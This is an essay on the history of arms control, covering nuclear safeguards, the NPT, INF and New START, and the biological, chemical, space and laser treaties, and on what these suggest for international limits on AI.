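The UN had disbanded its commission by 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws the lesson for AI that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The next major American proposal was more limited. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Under this programme, Atoms for Peace, countries could benefit from nuclear technology without waiting for the great powers to disarm.

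The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. It never became an important supplier of nuclear material, because the United States, the Soviet Union and others preferred to export reactors and fuel themselves. Its main work became checking that buyers kept their promises of peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, in return for the "inalienable right" to peaceful technology that China's 2021 resolution echoed. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate an end to the arms race. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that reaching this arrangement took about 25 years from the first bombs.

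The right to peaceful nuclear technology lets a country get much closer to a bomb. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a weapon, and enriching it for an ordinary power reactor takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran insisted that its enrichment plants were civilian as it built them, and the dispute over them was one cause of its war with the United States in 2026. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

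Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that some critics think the bargain has done more harm than good, because peaceful assistance led countries to build weapons they would not otherwise have built. Supporters can point out that in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s, and the actual number was lower. The treaty was not the only cause. American promises of protection also gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to want bombs of their own.

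### How inspectors count plutonium

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant works. Inspectors then check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If inspectors find 207 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. They weigh containers, take samples and measure radiation to check that the contents match the records. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

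The IAEA judges a discrepancy against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, but the IAEA allows for losses in manufacture. Inspectors also aim to detect missing material sooner if a state could use it more quickly. Their goal is about a month for separated plutonium and about a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel.

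Accounting is less exact in a large plant. If a factory processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore supplements the annual balance with cameras and more frequent checks. Even so, it can't prove that nothing is missing, but it tries to make detection likely enough that governments won't risk taking plutonium.

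Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, but two parts of the nuclear system would work less well for AI. The 8 kg threshold for plutonium has lasted for decades because physics limits how little a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Cameras in a nuclear store can reveal a violation because someone has to move the material, but people can misuse chips without moving them.

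### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they did not routinely enter.

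The inspectors had counted Iraq's declared material correctly. But the system was designed to catch a state diverting that material, and Iraq had mostly built a separate programme. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also started a rushed project to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its inspected reactors, but the Gulf War interrupted this work.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gave inspectors wider powers. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and much of its nuclear research. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a state that wants a secret programme can refuse it.

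Nuclear inspectors still depend on tips to find secret sites. An exiled opposition group made Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz public in 2002. A secret AI project might be harder to confirm after a tip, because enriching uranium leaves particles on walls and clothing, while training a model leaves no comparable trace once someone has wiped the computers. Before 1991, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme while inspectors checked only what it had declared, and an AI agreement that checks only declared data centres could fail in the same way.

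### Explosions for peaceful purposes

Nuclear explosives were the hardest case for the nuclear bargain because they too had proposed civilian uses. In the 1950s and 1960s engineers proposed using them to dig canals and harbours, create underground gas storage and release oil from rock. The United States carried out 27 such explosions, one of which dug a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120, several of them to put out burning gas wells.

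These were real civilian projects, but nobody could design an explosive that would move earth and be useless as a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. Under Article V, nuclear-armed countries would instead carry out peaceful explosions for them, with international observers and at a low price. No country ever used this service.

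India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India argued that a peaceful explosion met that condition, but its suppliers disagreed. Canada cut off its nuclear assistance, and exporting countries began to coordinate their controls through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said that the device had been a bomb.

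The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with each other after agreeing in July 1974 to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Either could have evaded the limit by calling a larger weapons test a peaceful explosion, so a second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to peaceful explosions. It allowed a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons if observers could measure each one separately, and it gave the other side the right to send observers to the largest groups. Neither country ever set off such a group.

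The Soviet Union set off its last peaceful nuclear explosion in 1988. During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but gave up on it, and the 1996 text prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force.

Negotiators succeeded in limiting nuclear explosions by treating military and peaceful ones alike. They first set the same limit on both and later tried to ban both. A cap on all large AI training runs would likewise apply regardless of purpose. But countries lost little by giving up peaceful explosions, because these left radioactive contamination and ordinary engineering could do most of the same jobs. They would lose far more by giving up the civilian uses of frontier AI, so a ban regardless of purpose looks realistic only for capabilities with little civilian value.

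### Limits the rivals set for themselves

Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly check countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals in separate agreements, beginning in 1972, and at first relied on satellites to verify compliance.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each other's inspectors watch. Soviet factories also posed a dual-use problem, because the first stage of the banned SS-20 missile closely resembled that of a permitted longer-range missile. American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk plant used an X-ray machine to tell which kind was leaving. This worked because a machine could measure a physical difference between the two missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help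 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers can't examine a model and prove, to the satisfaction of other experts, what harm it will do.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but its missile limits remained in force. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement should keep inspections in place for as long as its limits apply.

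New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying the country could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought its defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they were still keeping to the numerical limits.

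New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not accept. His administration wants China in any new agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate and complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia replies that Britain and France should then be covered too. China, with a little over 600 warheads compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, still refuses to join.

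The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that Russia and the United States both saw the need to begin talks quickly, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Ten months later, negotiations had still not begun, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev made that statement two years before the INF Treaty. But Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that five nuclear powers also repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and no new limits followed.

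Some smaller arrangements have survived. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and still run their risk reduction centres. It also suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China. China might accept this because it is unlikely to reach 700 even if it loads every launcher.

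It is hard to bring a country that is behind into an arms control agreement. China will not accept a nuclear limit that keeps it permanently weaker, and a limit high enough to suit it would not restrain it for some time. An AI cap would involve the same choice. Setting it above China's current level would make agreement easier but would let China and the United States keep racing, at least for a while.

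### Whether AI is similar enough

Scholars disagree about how much of this applies to AI. In a 2019 article, Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of new technologies, found some hope in nuclear history. He argued that arms races and the spread of weapons are not inevitable, because shared norms can slow them and small communities of experts can persuade governments to negotiate. But because complex military systems tend to have unforeseen accidents, he considered promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. If he is right, the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would offer less protection than it seems to.

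McNamara also thinks that norms and expert communities can help, but is more doubtful about copying the nuclear treaties. AI is easier to replicate than a nuclear weapon, private companies lead its development, and it affects so much of society that governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to tackle first. He suggests a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps encouraging the others to respond. He thinks the European Union is most likely to go first. That seems too hopeful, since the EU is well behind in AI and its restraint would give the United States and China little reason to slow down.

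McNamara also cites Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, who argued in 2023 that the nuclear model won't work for AI. Such critics see little hard evidence that AI threatens human survival and worry that the comparison distracts from more ordinary failures.

The physical differences matter most for enforcement. A bomb requires material that only large plants can produce, and frontier training requires chips that few factories can make, so McNamara compares tracking chips to tracking uranium. The comparison stops holding once a developer has trained a model. Someone who steals 8 kg of plutonium has enough for about one bomb, and the owner can discover the loss, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and allows more copies to be made for almost nothing.

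Trager accepts that software is easy to copy but thinks that large swarms of autonomous weapons will still need industrial resources. He proposes a non-proliferation system for them, in which a few powers could develop the weapons and others would give them up in return for security guarantees. The proposal is realistic about what great powers will surrender, but it would repeat the inequality of the nuclear treaty, and drones are already much cheaper and more widespread than nuclear weapons ever were. Trager also mentions a more promising precedent. The United States shared with the Soviet Union its technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. Rivals could similarly share methods of keeping AI under control without limiting what either side builds.

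Private companies' role in AI is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, governments controlled nearly all nuclear technology in 1946. Today companies do most of the work on AI, but many companies also run nuclear power stations under IAEA safeguards, and their governments are responsible for making them cooperate. The greater difficulty is AI's commercial value. Atomic energy had earned almost nothing when Baruch spoke, so few businesses stood to lose from strict control.

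Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects inspectors of AI to face many of the same tasks as nuclear inspectors, including protecting secrets and checking a whole country's stock of dual-use equipment. He thinks states are less willing to pay for AI inspections because they do not yet give AI's risks high priority, though this could change.

Zaidi and Dafoe raise a more serious problem. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, further warheads add little, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A government might therefore demand much more in return for limiting its AI than it did for limiting its warheads.

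Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons could do, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. Zaidi and Dafoe think the fear of atomic war helped make radical proposals acceptable in 1946. But it didn't produce an agreement, and the first American-Soviet limit on nuclear testing came only in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. By then both countries had large arsenals and had faced the same danger. A disaster caused by one country's AI might frighten both governments into negotiating, but each might also conclude that it needed better AI than the other.

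## What agreements on germs, chemicals, space and lasers show

Hospitals grow dangerous bacteria and factories make poisonous chemicals every day, whereas few people handle plutonium. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons therefore had to deal with ordinary laboratories and a huge civilian industry, as a limit on AI would. The great powers also promised to keep the Moon peaceful and, in a separate agreement, gave up one use of lasers before any army depended on it.

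| | Biological weapons (1972) | Chemical weapons (1993) | Outer space (1967) | Blinding lasers (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states gave up | Germs and toxins with no peaceful justification | Toxic chemicals for any purpose outside a permitted list | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit; bases and weapons on the Moon | Lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| Civilian use | Medicine and research stay legal | Industry, farming, medicine and research stay legal | Open to every country | No limits |
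| Checks | Complaints and yearly reports | Declarations and inspections | Visits to Moon stations; each state's own tracking | None |
| Main breach or suspicion | A vast Soviet programme | Attacks in Syria; nerve agent in Britain | A Soviet orbital missile; an alleged Russian nuclear weapon for use in space | No proven use in war |
| What followed | A confession in 1992, but no penalty | Disarmament, air strikes, loss of voting rights | A later ban on the missile; a Russian veto at the UN | Nothing to punish |

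### A germ weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of germ weapons but not their production or storage. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office, members of the 1972 convention promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

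The rule depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government may not fill storage tanks with it. Because the negotiators didn't list particular germs, the rule also covers any that scientists discover or design later, including with AI. Its weakness is that people working on defence sometimes make what they are defending against. In 2001 American officials acknowledged secret projects that included a small germ factory made from commercial equipment and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. They said the work was defensive, but a rival who saw only the equipment might have thought it was for making weapons.

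The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, CNAS notes, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto the investigation. Trager argues that states insisted on monitoring chemical weapons but not biological ones because they thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield. That is probably only part of the reason, since germs are also harder to inspect. A state can grow a dangerous quantity in weeks, using the same equipment as a vaccine plant, and destroy it before inspectors arrive.

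The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug business, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected that the plant was the source but had no right to visit it, and the programme remained largely hidden until one of its directors defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years because Russia would not open its military sites.

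Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its germ weapons but had no accepted way to prove it. Inspections might therefore have made Soviet cheating easier to catch and also weakened one motive for it.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss a determined cheat and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Both objections would also apply to AI inspections. The other members did not go ahead without the United States, and the convention still relies on yearly reports that many governments never send. In September 2025 Trump told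 the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might pick out suspicious purchases or research, but inspectors would still need to enter the sites.

Trager argues that the Biological Weapons Convention matters despite the Soviet programme, because only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons and scientists cannot admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can know what states would have built without the treaty. Still, a ban that makes a weapon shameful probably keeps some governments and many scientists away from it, even if the ban cannot stop a great power determined to cheat.

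### Toxic chemicals and permitted purposes

The closest legal model for a benign-use rule is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, policing and protection against chemical attack. They also include military uses that don't depend on poisoning people, so an army can keep toxic rocket fuel.

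Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on how it is used. A water company can store tonnes of chlorine to make drinking water safe, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once an air force puts it in a bomb. One odd result of this rule, as CNAS points out, is that police may use tear gas on rioters but soldiers may not use it on enemy troops.

Inspectors can't investigate everyone's intentions, so the negotiators added three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that need watching:

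- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics.

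Governments collect reports from their companies and pass them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Before the Covid pandemic, its inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year. They can set their instruments to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that a company's other recipes stay secret. Inspectors of AI developers would need a similar way to protect the developers' secrets.

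A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's governing council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote, so no single country has a veto. This is a stronger power than the MIRI draft treaty would give AI inspectors, but no state used it in the convention's first quarter-century. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

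Companies had a commercial reason to accept the convention, because members may not sell the more dangerous listed chemicals to countries outside it. American chemical manufacturers supported ratification partly to avoid losing customers. A treaty on AI might win over chip makers in the same way if most of their customers' governments joined.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of them under OPCW supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023, after missing its original deadline by 16 years. This is the best example of rival powers giving up a whole class of weapon under inspection. Outside the nuclear field, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts only one other major agreement since 1945 with verification requirements. That treaty covered tanks, aircraft and other conventional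 forces in Europe, and its members have abandoned it.

### Syria, Russia and the limits of the chemical ban

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The two countries agreed on little else about the war, but both preferred this plan to American bombing.

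Syria had not declared everything. Investigators later found that its forces had kept using chlorine and, in 2017, sarin. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria. OPCW members, who could decide by majority vote, responded in 2018 by giving the organisation itself the power to identify attackers. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The United States and its allies also bombed Syrian targets twice. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

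The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The schedules did not list Novichoks until members added them in 2019. The general rule already banned using one to kill, but inspectors had been looking for other chemicals. The OPCW has since found tear gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine, but has not said who used it.

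### Writing the same rule for AI

A similar rule might let states hold or run advanced AI only for permitted purposes, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Negotiators could add a list of dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens or attacking power stations, and expand it as new ones appeared. The general rule would cover whatever the list missed, which would be sensible for a technology that changes so quickly.

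A limit on how AI is used would be much harder to enforce than one on chemicals. Inspectors can often infer a chemical's purpose from its amount, since no civilian use requires a tonne of sarin. They can infer much less from the number of chips running a model, because a hospital and a targeting unit may need equally many. Armies could also change their software between inspections. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would alert inspectors to such changes, but warn that a harmless update just before a conflict could look like a violation and worsen the crisis.

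Negotiators would also have to decide whether to permit military uses of AI. The chemical convention permits most of what armies do with chemicals, including making explosives, and forbids only using them as poison. The powers could accept the convention because they thought they could manage without poison. An AI rule that permitted military uses as broadly would not restrict most of what rivals fear, while one that excluded them altogether would require the powers to give up a technology they expect to depend on.

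### What "peaceful" means in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 includes a vague requirement that states use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but it specifically bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. It also bans states from placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The requirement of peaceful use does not explicitly cover the space around the Earth, where almost all satellites are.

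Governments disagreed from the start about what "peaceful" meant. The Soviet Union at first argued that it meant non-military and complained about American spy satellites. The United States held that it meant non-aggressive, which would allow satellites that photograph missile bases or guide ships. Soviet objections faded once Moscow had its own spy satellites. The American reading has largely prevailed in practice, and armies now use satellites for communications, navigation and targeting. China, the United States, India and Russia have also tested weapons that destroy satellites, which the treaty does not forbid.

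The precise promise has lasted longer, although the Soviet Union came close to breaking it. In the late 1960s it developed a missile that could put a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this did not break the treaty, since the warhead would not complete an orbit. The two countries agreed to ban such missiles in a 1979 treaty that never took effect, and Moscow retired them a few years later. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space, but Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban, and China abstained.

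The Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's stations on the Moon. CNAS counts this as a method of verification, though nobody has built a station there. The ban on orbiting bombs was easier to keep because missiles on land and in submarines served the same purpose better.

Governments would probably interpret "peaceful" AI as loosely as they have interpreted "peaceful" uses of space. China's 2021 resolution did not define the word either, so each government could apply it to what its own forces were already doing. A ban on a specific use of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, would leave less room for argument.

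### A laser ban based on purpose

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers to damage enemy soldiers' eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs. States banned such weapons in October 1995, in a protocol to the convention under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The United States, China and Russia have all accepted the protocol.

The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions, but it doesn't limit how powerful a laser can be. Lamberth and Scharre think this was wise, because the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop. Armies kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and, more recently, shooting down drones. CNAS adds that they can still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so they gave up little that was useful in battle.

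The protocol has held even though nobody inspects military lasers under it. But CNAS suspects that if lasers meant for other purposes began accidentally blinding many soldiers, armies would soon start blinding people deliberately.

An AI ban could borrow the words "specifically designed" to cover a narrow product, such as a drone whose software looks for human faces. But a general-purpose model may be able to attack hospitals or make nerve agents because it has learned a lot about computers and chemistry, even though its developers didn't design it specifically for either. A ban based on the designer's purpose would miss such a model, and enforcing one based on the user's purpose would require evidence of what the user was doing.

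### Early rules on aircraft and submarines

In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, but several of the main European powers stayed out. By then aeroplanes had flown, and armies were becoming interested in them. Germany bombed the Belgian city of Liège from an airship within weeks of war breaking out in 1914.

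A separate rule of 1907 forbade attacks on "undefended" cities. Lamberth and Scharre explain that the negotiators did not foresee how weak air defences would be. A city with a few guns counted as defended even though they could not protect its people, so the rule helped least in the cities most likely to be bombed.

The old rules for capturing merchant ships required a submarine to surface, give a warning and see to the crew's safety before sinking a vessel. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Five powers agreed on stricter limits in 1922, but France never ratified them. Governments restated the old rules in 1930 and 1936, although the First World War had already shown that they did not work.

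The Second World War ended that attempt too. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that American submarines fought the same way.

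A rule that a person must approve every strike by an autonomous weapon could fail for the same reason as the submarine rule. It looks workable when the operator has a good radio link and plenty of time. But if jamming cuts the link, or the enemy's machines react faster than people can, the side that keeps the rule may lose its weapons. Each government would feel strong pressure to abandon the rule in wartime, the only time it would matter much.

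### What 44 attempts do and do not tell us

Lamberth and Scharre base their conclusions on a survey of 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules about poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. By the survey's ratings, 29 worked at least partly. Another 12 failed, collapsed or soon lapsed, and there is too little evidence to judge three ancient rules.

Rulers who tried to restrict guns had very different results. Japan's government took control of gun-making in the early 1600s and ordered very few guns, and the country mostly did without them for 250 years. Japan was isolated and had no serious enemy. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but lifted the limit 20 years later when he went to war with France. The United States, China and Russia all have serious rivals, as England did.

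The success rate of about two-thirds covers only restrictions that somebody attempted. Nobody made a serious effort to ban radar or the jet engine by treaty, so neither counts as a failure. As a hypothetical example, if armies adopted another 200 important technologies that nobody tried to limit, the share with a successful limit would fall from 66% to 12%. CNAS acknowledges this and says it is asking why arms control succeeds in some cases, not why it is rare.

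Some of the successes also required states to give up almost nothing. States have kept weapons off the Moon, but none has yet had much use for them there. Governments tend to negotiate about weapons they already half expect to give up, so the survey is better evidence of which limits last than of how likely the great powers are to accept one on AI.

### Which features of success AI shares

The most common feature of these agreements is that what they limit has little military value. Trager writes that arms control generally does not happen "when it limits the power of the powerful". AI as a whole has too much military value to fit this pattern, but some uses, such as helping to make germ weapons, have little.

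Complete bans have also lasted better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. A complete ban on military AI is not achievable, but negotiators have sometimes made a partial ban look complete. The treaties on landmines and cluster bombs say "never under any circumstances", while their definitions exempt several weapons that members wanted to keep. CNAS thinks such exemptions work for weapons that already exist, because the drafters know what they are leaving out. This approach might therefore work for today's armed drones, but it is unlikely to work for systems that nobody has built.

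The agreement on blinding lasers was easier to reach because no army yet relied on them. That advantage is fading quickly for AI, as the new American command for autonomous warfare suggests. A limit on frontier training would at least need few participants, but a limit on drones would need many.

Many lasting bans grew out of older ones. People condemned poison as a weapon for thousands of years before the chemical convention. AI has no such history, but some of its worst uses fall under existing bans. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company reported that they had set a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours the model generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that appeared more toxic. Most would not be on the chemical convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but a state that developed one as a weapon would still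 break the convention. The United States, China and Russia could agree on how to test models for this ability without negotiating a new ban.
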